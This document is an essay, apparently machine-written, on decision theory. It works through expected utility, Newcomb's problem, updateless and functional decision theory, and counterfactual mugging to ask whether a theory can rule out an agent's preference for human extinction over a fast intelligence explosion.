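# Should a decision theory restrict what an agent values, or take its values as given?

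## Decision problems, utility functions and updateless decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has options, beliefs about where each option leads, and preferences among the results.

Decision theorists usually take an agent's preferences as given, and the theory picks the action that serves them best. People disagree about whether this separation always holds, most sharply in the case of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. They disagree about whether UDT, properly understood, could rule out some preferences. One test case is a preference for doom (human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of the future) over a fast intelligence explosion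 (a rapid, self-reinforcing growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level). Settling the disagreement requires knowing what a decision theory consists of and where preferences enter it.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has four parts: the agent's options, the possible worlds (the ways things might be for all the agent knows), the agent's beliefs, expressed as probabilities for what would happen under each option, and its utility function. The utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The gap between two numbers shows how much better the agent likes one outcome than the other.

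The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the option, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. In symbols, slightly simplified from the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give in *Functional Decision Theory*:

EU(a) = Σ p(o if a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

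Suppose a walker puts the chance of rain at 30%. She gives a dry walk with her hands free a utility of 10, a dry walk with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 8 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she takes it. A second walker has the same beliefs and the same other utilities, but he gives getting soaked a 9 because he enjoys it. For him, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, so he leaves it. Both walkers maximize expected utility given their own values, so the formula gives no grounds for calling either of them mistaken.

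John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived such numbers from preferences alone in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with the proof added in the 1947 edition). They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and assumed that these meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. And if she prefers A to B, mixing each in the same proportion with the same third lottery does not change that preference. They proved that any agent who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. The first walker's 8 therefore means that she is indifferent between a walk with the umbrella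 and a gamble with an 80% chance of the free-handed dry walk and a 20% chance of the soaking. Her utility function summarises the preferences she already has rather than rating them as good or bad, though philosophers disagree about whether the conditions themselves restrict what she can prefer.

Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if a" in the formula. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, so the agent picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had performed. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000 in plain view. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only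 that box. An evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes only the closed box. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already settled, so both boxes always hold $1,000 more than the closed box alone, and she takes both.

Both agents want money, and want it equally. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who says that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" but differ over the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate actions. If this is also true of UDT, much of the dispute is already settled. But UDT has a more unusual structure than either of its older rivals, so we need to describe that structure before we can tell whether Joyce's claim applies.

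### World programs, histories and policies

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and an input, X, which is a string of bits holding all its memories and sense data. It has to return an output, Y. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X, rather than something else.

The first consequences of S returning Y on input X are purely mathematical. Every program that calls S with input X as a subroutine gets Y back, and what the program does next depends on Y. Dai calls these the computational consequences of the choice. Logical consequences are a wider class, because a program may contain, in place of S, different code that always gives the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who sees one return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 can be fairly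 sure that the other returns the same answer for the same sum, and no signal has to pass between them.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a program too, called a world program, with S running somewhere inside it. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in has a list of world programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each program produces an execution history, a record of everything that happens as it runs, and these histories replace the outcomes in the ordinary formula. The utility function therefore takes a list of histories, one for each world program, and returns a number. If what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in another, the function splits into the usual probability for each world program and utility for each history. The general form also allows preferences that span several worlds.

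Working out what all these programs would do is a hard problem for an agent, and Dai does not claim to have solved it. He assumes a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies probabilities, but does not specify how it works.

A short formal note by McAllister, *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, strips the proposal down to its definitions. Before there is a UDT1 algorithm at all (UDT1 is the 2009 version), its writer has to specify:

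- the inputs X that it might receive and the outputs Y that it might produce;
- for each world program, the execution histories that it might have, so far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which assigns a real number to every list E of histories;
- a mathematical intuition M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds run as in E if the algorithm returns Y on input X.

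On receiving X, the algorithm computes for every possible output

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all lists of histories E

and returns the output with the highest total. It is the same weighted sum as the walker's. The novelty is in the treatment of evidence. An ordinary agent uses what it has observed to strike worlds off the list, and then weighs its options across the worlds that remain. A UDT1 agent strikes nothing off. Its observation X serves only to pick out the places in the world programs where its answer will appear.

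Dai soon found a fault in this, and he restates the case that exposed it in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a later collection of his older posts. Omega, the all-purpose superhuman predictor of this literature, tells an agent that it has just been copied and that each copy has a number, 1 or 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; if they choose alike, neither gets anything. A UDT1 agent that reads "1" asks what would follow from returning A on input 1, and what would follow from returning B. The answer turns on what the same code returns on input 2, which is a separate question, and the problem is symmetrical, so nothing favours either letter. If the code breaks ties by taking the first letter of the alphabet, both copies say A and both go home with nothing. (A mathematical intuition with the right lopsided expectations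 would rescue them, but nothing in the definition of UDT1 guarantees one.)

UDT1.1 is the repair. The agent puts its input aside and compares whole policies, a policy being a complete plan that says what to do for each possible input. With two inputs and two outputs there are four:

| On input 1 | On input 2 | Total for the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
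| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, and any fixed rule will do to choose between them, because both copies run the same computation before either looks at its number. Say they settle on the second row. Copy 1 then looks up its entry and returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each collects $10. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f in place of an input and an output, and the algorithm finds the f with the highest

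EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

once and for all. When an input arrives, it returns f(X). It has no further sums to do.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory is so named because the agent does not revise its probabilities after an observation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows what an agent can lose and gain by not doing so. Omega, who is perfectly honest, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails, which Omega can work out. Nesov adds that the game will never recur, and that the coin is deterministic, so there is no parallel branch of reality in which another version of the agent receives the $10,000.

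| Policy | If tails | If heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on the coin landing tails gives the heads column probability zero. It then compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An agent that follows UDT1.1 evaluates both rows using its prior, the weights it gave the two worlds before any observation. It picks the first row, so it pays when it sees tails, even though it knows how the coin landed and doesn't hope that Omega will relent.

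Dai writes the same problem as a short program (with the sides of the coin swapped, which makes no difference) and gives the agent an opening balance of $100. If the agent pays, it ends with $0 in one run and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both runs, so the gap is again $4,950. Paying can still be better if Omega sometimes errs. Because the prize is a hundred times the payment, paying has the higher average as long as Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to predict "pay" for an agent that pays than for one that refuses.

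Nesov asked whether paying is rational, and some of his first readers said it was not, because the coin has already landed and, with no second round, paying only loses $100. Others replied with the reverse case, in which Omega says, "I would have given you $10,000, but I worked out that you would have refused me on tails." Anyone told this would wish they were the kind of person who pays, and before the toss this visit was as likely as the one in which Omega asks for $100. Nesov notes that someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay. An updateless agent behaves as if it had signed such a contract.

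The instinct to refuse to pay is weaker in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for acting as one would have committed to act. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the passenger has nothing more to gain by paying, so causal and evidential agents, as usually defined, would keep the money. The driver can tell this and leaves them in the desert. Many people feel it is sensible to pay. The case is close in structure to Nesov's, with the one large difference that the hitchhiker who pays has already benefited, while the person whom Omega asks for $100 never will.

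MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate this issue from the older dispute by classifying decision theories on two axes. The first is how the agent connects its choice with the results, whether through evidence, physical causation, or the kind of logical dependence that links the two calculators. The second is whether the agent conditions on what it has observed. Their example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor fills the large box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential agents that update both take the two boxes and average $11,000. The updateless version of either takes one box and averages $990,010. All of these agents want money, and the difference in their winnings comes entirely from when they calculate the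 expected payoff.

An agent that does not update can still learn from experience. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one by one and, before each draw, has to state the probability of red, with a score that rewards accuracy. A UDT agent looks for the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. The policy's answer after one red ball affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, so the other orders do not matter when choosing that answer. Four in nine of the orders that begin with red have red second, so the best answer is 4/9, the same probability an agent would reach by updating. The two procedures differ only when an answer given in one world has effects in another, and Omega's prediction is designed to create such an effect.

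Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the agent's prior. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, then at Nesov's stakes a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore the better policy only if p is below about 33%.

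### Where the utility function comes in

UDT also needs a utility function. The sums above treat money as utility, an assumption Dai states when he sets the utility of a balance equal to the balance. Suppose instead that an agent starts with its last $100, and that balances of $0, $100 and $10,100 have utilities of 0, 10 and 15. Paying is now worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 and refusing is worth 10, so an agent following UDT refuses Omega.

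One of Nesov's readers proposed a version with much higher stakes. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would want on full reflection. It came up tails, and Omega asks the agent to blow up this one. The reader concluded, ironically, that a good updateless agent would be glad of the offer. It would be if its utility function counts each region equally, because accepting then has an expected gain of half of ten regions minus half of one. It would decline if its utility function gives the destruction of the existing world more than ten times the weight of gaining one such region. UDT specifies how to calculate and compare the expected utilities in both cases, but not how much weight the destruction should get.

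Both formal statements of the theory take the utility function as an input. Dai writes that S is "coded with" a list of the programs that it cares about and a utility function over their histories. In McAllister's note, U is on the list of things that somebody has to specify before the algorithm exists. UDT1 selects an output and UDT1.1 selects a policy. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai sketches a third version, which he was not very happy with, that selects a program for the agent to turn itself into and how much time to spend before doing so. In all three versions, the agent ranks the candidates by a utility function that it did not derive. Dai does name one difficulty about values, which is how to translate human preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs. A commenter under the 2009 post made the same distinction with a comparison to engineering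 software, which can calculate how a building will behave under load but still needs somebody to enter the building's plan.

The formalism requires only that U assign a real number to every list of execution histories. A programmer who wanted an agent to prefer extinction to a fast intelligence explosion could give higher numbers to the histories that end in extinction, and the algorithm would run just as well as with the order reversed. So if updateless decision theory forbids such a preference, the prohibition must come from something other than the definition of U.

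## The disputed preference and four meanings of "constrain"

Suppose an agent distinguishes three futures. In one, machine intelligence improves gradually and humanity has time to adapt. The other two are doom and a fast intelligence explosion. The agent ranks gradual progress first, doom second and the explosion last. It has to choose between two policies, and it believes they would lead to the three futures with these probabilities (the figures are only for illustration):

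| Policy | Gradual progress | Doom | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the agent gives gradual progress a utility of 1, doom 0 and the explosion −1. Policy A then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.1, and policy B has 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4. The agent chooses B, which makes doom four times as likely as A does. A second agent has the same beliefs and utilities, except that it gives the explosion 0.5. For this agent, A has an expected utility of 0.7 and B has 0.55, so it chooses A.

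Both policies offer the same chance of gradual progress, so the comparison comes down to the 0.3 of probability that B moves from the explosion to doom:

EU(B) − EU(A) = 0.3 × (U(doom) − U(explosion))

Any agent that prefers doom to the explosion, however slightly, will choose B. The strength of that preference matters when the policies also differ in their chance of gradual progress. Suppose policy C gives a 0.3 chance of gradual progress, a 0.7 chance of doom and no chance of an explosion. The first agent values C at 0.3 and would choose it over A, giving up two fifths of its chance of the best future to avoid the explosion. The second agent also values C at 0.3 but values A at 0.7, so it would choose A.

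UDT's maximisation step works equally well for both agents. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls the use of expected utility a "temporary placeholder" until someone works out how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics. A replacement could change how the algorithm weighs uncertain histories, but it would still need the agent's preferences over histories as an input.

UDT can change how a preference shows up in behaviour. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent can let an explosion happen or prevent it by choosing doom. On heads, an explosion will follow unless Omega steps in and secures gradual progress, which it will do only if it predicts that the agent would let the explosion happen on tails. For the first agent, the policy of letting it happen is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the policy of choosing doom is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. So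 an updateless agent that sees tails lets the explosion happen, even though it would rather have doom. The second agent does the same, with 0.75 against 0.25. The first agent's ranking hasn't changed, though someone watching it might conclude that UDT had removed its preference for doom. It accepts the explosion on tails only because that policy gave it an even chance of gradual progress.

### Why the agent might prefer doom

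We can't tell from the utility of −1 why the agent dislikes the explosion so much. The agent might dislike the explosion for its own sake, which would make its preference for doom final. Or it might expect the explosion to lead to something else it dislikes, such as great suffering, and prefer doom to avoid that, which would make the preference instrumental.

The instrumental version can produce both sets of numbers above. Suppose the agent cares only about how people's lives go. It gives an explosion without great suffering a utility of 1, the same as gradual progress, and an explosion with great suffering −4. If s is the probability that an explosion brings great suffering, then

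U(explosion) = (1 − s) × 1 + s × (−4) = 1 − 5s

This comes to −1 at s = 0.4, so the agent chooses policy B, and to 0.5 at s = 0.1, so the agent chooses policy A. The choice switches at s = 0.2, where doom and the explosion are equally good. The two agents might therefore have the same values and disagree only about how likely an explosion is to go badly. If so, evidence that s is below 0.2 could talk the first agent out of its preference for doom, without any argument about its values.

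People usually treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai observes that we think of beliefs as right or wrong, but think of values that way much less, if at all. His example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would replace people's false beliefs with true ones, but treat their values "with much more respect." If the first agent's estimate of s was too high, correcting it would remove the preference for doom, but if the preference was final, there would be no false belief to correct.

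A preference for doom can also follow from a general theory of value that says nothing about doom. Average utilitarians judge a future by the average happiness of everyone who ever lives. As Stuart Armstrong notes in *Doomsday argument for anthropic decision theory*, they want future generations that would be happier than the average and don't want those that would be less happy. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average happiness of 6, and that either of the futures without doom would add another 900 billion:

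| Future | Happiness of the added people | Average | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress | 7 | 6.9 | 6,900 |
| Doom | nobody added | 6 | 600 |
| Explosion | 5 | 5.1 | 5,100 |

The average utilitarian reaches the disputed ranking, though nobody in the table has a bad life. A total utilitarian, who adds up happiness instead of averaging it, puts the explosion far above doom. The average utilitarian's preference still depends on her belief about how happy people would be after an explosion. If she learned that the figure was 8 rather than 5, she would calculate an average of 7.8 and rank the explosion first.

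Beliefs about whether an explosion will happen at all are another matter, because they can change the agent's choice and leave its ranking as it was. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a speculative LessWrong post, argues that writing a generally intelligent program from scratch may be computationally intractable. On this view evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck, which in an infinite universe was bound to strike somewhere. Commenters objected that fairly simple heuristics often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. The post's author soon called its treatment of this luck "unforgivably oversimplified" and hoped to redo the analysis with UDT. (The post also still expected superhuman intelligence, through the modification of human brains.)

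Suppose, though, that an argument of this kind persuaded the first agent that a fast explosion was impossible, and the agent moved all of that probability to gradual progress. Policy A would then give a 0.9 probability of gradual progress and 0.1 of doom, and policy B would give 0.6 and 0.4. The agent would now choose A, by 0.9 to 0.6, because there would be no explosion for B to prevent. It would still prefer doom to an explosion.

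Testing whether an agent's preference for doom is final requires describing an explosion without the usual reasons for fearing one, in which people keep control of their future, nobody suffers, and everyone is as happy as they would have been under gradual progress. An agent that believes this description and still prefers extinction has a final preference for doom over the explosion, or at least dislikes something about explosions that the description left in. The final preference is the kind that bears on whether a decision theory can restrict values, since ordinary evidence can address the other kinds.

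### Four claims about a forbidden preference

Someone who says that a decision theory rules out this preference could mean that the preference is inconsistent with the agent's other preferences, that the theory's formalism cannot express it, that an agent who had it would choose to change it, or that wanting such a thing is irrational. An argument for one of these claims may not support the other three.

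**Inconsistency.** Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Her utility function would have to satisfy U(tea) > U(coffee) > U(cocoa) > U(tea), which is impossible. Her preferences are inconsistent however good or bad the drinks are. The disputed ranking can be represented by a utility function with the values 1, 0 and −1, so it could be inconsistent only with the agent's other preferences.

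Suppose the agent ranks doom above the explosion but chooses policy A. Both policies give a probability of 0.5 to gradual progress, 0.1 to doom and 0.1 to the explosion. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, which goes to the explosion under A and to doom under B. These preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that mixing two options with the same third lottery must not change which one the agent prefers. The agent must change something to be consistent. It could choose B or rank the explosion above doom, and consistency does not favour either change.

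A critic might also find that the agent's preference conflicts with one of its general principles. If the agent claims to care only about total happiness, and expects the numbers in the table above, then it ought to prefer the explosion. This argument works only against agents who accept the principle.

UDT's utility function cannot express an agent's wish for money to go to itself rather than to its exact copy, whichever one it turns out to be. The function takes execution histories, which describe each world from the outside. In the game with two numbered copies, a history can record that copy 1 received $10 and copy 2 received nothing, but not which of them is "me".

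Nothing similar prevents the theory from expressing the preference for doom. A history in which humanity dies out differs from one in which machine intelligence takes off, and the utility function can give either the higher number. To make the preference inexpressible, the theory would need a narrower class of utility functions, for instance only those on which extra computation never makes a world worse. If an intelligence explosion then counted as the doomed world with more computation added, no permitted function could rank doom above it. The restriction would follow from the mathematics, but one could still ask why the mathematics should have that form.

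The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a stranger case in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*. He wants decision theory to leave people's ultimate desires largely free, and then considers somebody whose only basic desire is to fail to maximise expected utility. If she knows her own desires perfectly, Schwarz says, then arguably all her options always have the same expected utility. We can see why by giving an act a utility of 1 if it fails to maximise expected utility and 0 if it succeeds. If her options differed in expected utility, the best would be worth 0 and a worse one would be worth 1, which is a contradiction. So all her options tie, each counts as maximising, and no choice can satisfy her desire.

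The trouble arises because her desire is about the theory's own verdicts, so an act's utility depends on its expected utility. An agent that prefers doom does not create this loop, because its desire is about the outside world and it can calculate the utilities of doom and the explosion before it compares any policies.

**A preference the agent would change.** A woman choosing today between $100 in thirty days and $110 in thirty-one days takes the $110, but she knows that on the thirtieth day she will want the $100 immediately. She would get rid of that future impatience today if she could, because it conflicts with her own present preferences.

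Suppose the first agent can take a pill that raises its utility for the explosion from −1 to 0.5. It has to judge the pill by its current utilities. If it declines the pill, it will choose policy B, which is worth 0.4. If it takes the pill, it will choose policy A, which is worth only 0.1 by its current utilities. So it declines the pill and keeps its preference for doom, for the same reason it would keep almost any preference.

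The agent would take the pill in some circumstances. Suppose other people can tell what it prefers and will cooperate with it only if it stops preferring doom, and that with their help the chances become 0.8 for gradual progress, 0.05 for doom and 0.15 for the explosion. By the agent's present utilities, taking the pill then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, compared with 0.4 for staying as it is. But the agent's reason to change depends on what those people happen to demand. If they insisted on a preference for doom instead, an agent without one might have just as good a reason to acquire it. To show that UDT rules the preference out in this sense, one would need a reason for changing it that applies to every updateless agent that has it, regardless of whom the agent deals with.

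**Irrational content.** Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist with what he called Future-Tuesday Indifference. The man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. Given a choice between a mild headache on Wednesday and agony next Tuesday, he picks the agony. His preferences when he makes the choice need not contain a cycle, a utility function can express them, and he may have no wish to be any different. Many people still think he is irrational, because a pain's falling on a Tuesday seems to be no reason at all to disregard it. (The example is not perfectly clean. When Tuesday comes he minds the agony like anyone else, and may then wish that he had chosen differently.)

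How closely the preference for doom resembles this depends on why the agent objects to the explosion. Someone who fears suffering or the loss of human control has a recognisable reason, even if he exaggerates the danger. The closest parallel to the hedonist would be an agent that compares two futures with the same people, equally happy and equally free, one reached in five years and the other in a century, and would rather see humanity go extinct than have the faster one. It is hard to see why speed alone should matter that much. But finding the preference baffling doesn't show that it is contradictory, and the agent can reply that it simply minds speed.

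Schwarz describes the expected utility theory that interests philosophers as a general account of how to pursue whatever goals one has, given what one knows, "without putting substantive constraints" on those goals. On this understanding, the theory doesn't rule out the final preference for doom. Someone who calls that preference irrational, even if they are right, needs to add a requirement on what agents may prefer and argue separately that extinction is the worse outcome.

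## The case for taking values as given

The classic argument that rationality cannot judge what people ultimately want comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. In Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asked whether reason can oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike. His answer goes roughly like this:

1. Reason discovers what is true and what is false, including what causes what.
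2. Only something that represents the world can be true or false.
3. A desire does not represent the world. A thirsty man may have beliefs about where the water is, but his thirst is not a claim about anything.
4. So reason cannot find a desire false, and it has no other grounds for condemning one.

Hume traced the complaint that a desire is unreasonable to two possible mistakes: the desire may depend on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. If the person has made neither mistake, he wrote, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the desire. It is not contrary to reason, in his example, to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" (Hume Texts Online).

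A preference for doom that rests on an exaggerated fear of suffering involves the first mistake, and reason can correct it. An agent that wants to avoid the explosion but picks policy A because it misread which policy makes explosions less likely has chosen the wrong means. But if an agent has a final preference for doom and picks policy B, Hume would find nothing to correct.

Hume's conclusion is stronger than most decision theorists want. He also held that a person can prefer what she admits is her own lesser good without going against reason. Taken literally, this means that reason does not require people to maximise anything. A walker who knows that the umbrella would serve her better, and still leaves it at home, has made no false judgement. Modern Humeans usually add that an agent's preferences must be consistent with one another. The philosopher John Broome has argued that this moderate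 position is unstable.

Zack M. Davis and Vladimir Nesov briefly stated the view in *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* (2009), a LessWrong wiki entry. They wrote that decision theory helps an agent to win but does not specify "what constitutes a win", and that rationality by itself "cannot constrain what you want". Davis's first version made an exception for logically contradictory wants, and Nesov added one for people who are wrong about what they want.

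Humeans accept that rationality requires people to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard asks why it would require this if there is no reason to have those ends. Suppose the walker wants to stay dry, knows that only the umbrella will keep her dry, and leaves it behind anyway. A Humean would like to call this irrational, but also thinks that her wanting to stay dry is just a fact about her, and it isn't obvious how such a fact could require her to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also reasons in favour of ends. A Humean might answer that someone who does nothing to pursue a goal doesn't really have that goal. But then nobody could ever violate the requirement, and Korsgaard doubts that a requirement nobody can violate is a requirement at all.

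If she is right, purely instrumental rationality is incomplete, but it does not follow that preferring doom is irrational, because her argument does not settle which ends there are reasons to have. Parfit's hedonist, who does not care about agony on future Tuesdays, is a more direct challenge to Hume because critics can call one particular desire irrational. The example depends on the reader's reaction, though, and a Humean can consistently find the man merely strange.

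### Scoring theories by the utility their agents obtain

A different argument comes from how decision theorists compare theories. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT in which the agent asks which output of its own decision function would have the best results. They defend it mainly on the basis of how much utility its agents would obtain on average if they faced a problem repeatedly.

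Newcomb's problem favours evidential agents over causal ones, while the smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, does the reverse. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, with dollars standing for utility. A standard evidential agent would treat her own smoking as evidence that she has the lesion, so she abstains and gives up $1,000 without becoming any safer. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) distinguishes between a predictor, who models her decision, and a lesion, which doesn't, so she takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

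| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | H |
| Causal | $11,000 | H + $1,000 |
| Functional | $990,000 | H + $1,000 |

Here H is $1,000,000 times the chance of escaping the cancer, which is the same whichever theory the agent follows. (Some philosophers have modified evidential decision theory so that its agents smoke, but those agents then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

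The table would be meaningless if the three agents wanted different things. That gives an argument for leaving the utility function alone:

1. One decision theory is better than another if its agents obtain more utility on the same problems.
2. Comparing amounts of utility requires a single scale, so the agents in a comparison must share a utility function.
3. A theory that could set the utility function could get a perfect score without choosing well, by making its agents want whatever happens.
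4. So the utility function belongs to the problem, and the theory has to work with it.

The cheating would be easy. The causal agent leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000. If we gave her a utility of 1 for having exactly $1,000 and 0 for any other sum, she would get the highest possible score without choosing any better than before.

A theory can also get an undeserved score if a problem rewards or punishes agents for the theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. It would do very well with a predictor who rewards its followers and punishes everyone else. They therefore restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard,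 since the predictor fills the box for anyone who will leave the $1,000 behind, whatever their reasons. A problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to followers of evidential decision theory is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of fairness is incomplete. Suppose somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the FDT agent always receives it, while agents with other theories might escape. This seems to treat the FDT agent unfairly, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general rule that explains why, and no formal account of what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

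The restriction to fair problems also excludes cases that reward agents merely for having the right values. In the earlier pill example, other people offered to cooperate with an agent only if it stopped preferring doom. They were responding to the agent's ranking itself, not to anything it did because of the ranking. Success in such a case is therefore not evidence for a decision theory that forbids the ranking.

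Causal decision theorists reject the scoring method. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel concedes that she would have been better off as the refusing type, but she says that Irene had better options and that taking the money was the reasonable choice given the type Rachel was. Yudkowsky replies that Rachel envies Irene only her choice, and could have made the same one. Both women want money, so Joyce can reject the scoring method and still take Rachel's values as given.

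A more serious problem is that the third premise only covers theories that fit an agent's values to whatever happens. A theory could instead forbid certain rankings before anyone faces a problem, and its agents could still lose. Suppose a theory uses the ordinary formula but never lets an agent value the explosion below 0.5. The agent that values the explosion at −1 would then choose policy A. By its own utilities, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.4, so it loses 0.3 by following the restrictive theory. A defender of the restriction will reply that the agent's own scale is mistaken, and that on the corrected scale A wins by 0.7 to 0.55. The scoring method provides no way to choose between the two scales, so the argument gives a reason to reject the restrictive theory only to someone who already thinks that an agent's own values set the standard.

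### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

The slogan that the utility function "is not up for grabs", which gave the wiki entry its title, goes back at least to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where Yudkowsky uses it in an aside replying to the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee had argued that an agent must have a bounded utility function (one with a ceiling) or else be open to a Dutch book over infinite time. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky wrote that he loves life without limit, and that he would reject a theory that loses by his standards rather than change those standards. He compared McGee's advice to deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that Newcomb's problem no longer makes one's favourite theory look bad.

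Yudkowsky also argues that when a theory conflicts with an agent's values, the theory should change, not the values. This is a stronger claim than the one about scoring, since anyone can agree that we must not adjust an agent's values to make a theory look better.

His own example shows how hard it can be to know one's own utility function. He says that for any finite number of years N, he would turn down an 80.0001% chance of living N years in favour of an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (1 followed by a googol zeros). He takes this to imply that his utility function is unbounded, but a bounded one could produce the same preference. Suppose death has utility 0, finite lives have utilities that rise towards 1 as they get longer, and living forever has utility 2. The gamble on N years then always has an expected utility below 0.800001, and the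 gamble he prefers has one above 1.6. If the utility of finite lives were unbounded, his preference would require living forever to have infinite utility. That would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that some gamble between death and eternal life is exactly as good as an ordinary lifespan.

Yudkowsky may still value life without limit despite this example, but then it is harder to blame the theory for the losses. Suppose someone's utility is the number of years she lives, and she expects to live another 50. She can repeatedly take an even-odds bet that triples her remaining years if she wins and kills her immediately if she loses. Each bet multiplies her expected years by 1.5. After ten bets, the expectation is about 2,900 years, and her chance of being alive is less than one in a thousand. If she accepts every bet, she is certain to die, but wherever she plans to stop, one more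 bet would have been better according to her values. Replacing the theory won't give her a best policy, because there isn't one. She can keep her values and stop at some arbitrary point, which Yudkowsky could accept. McGee's side can fairly answer that her values cause the problem.

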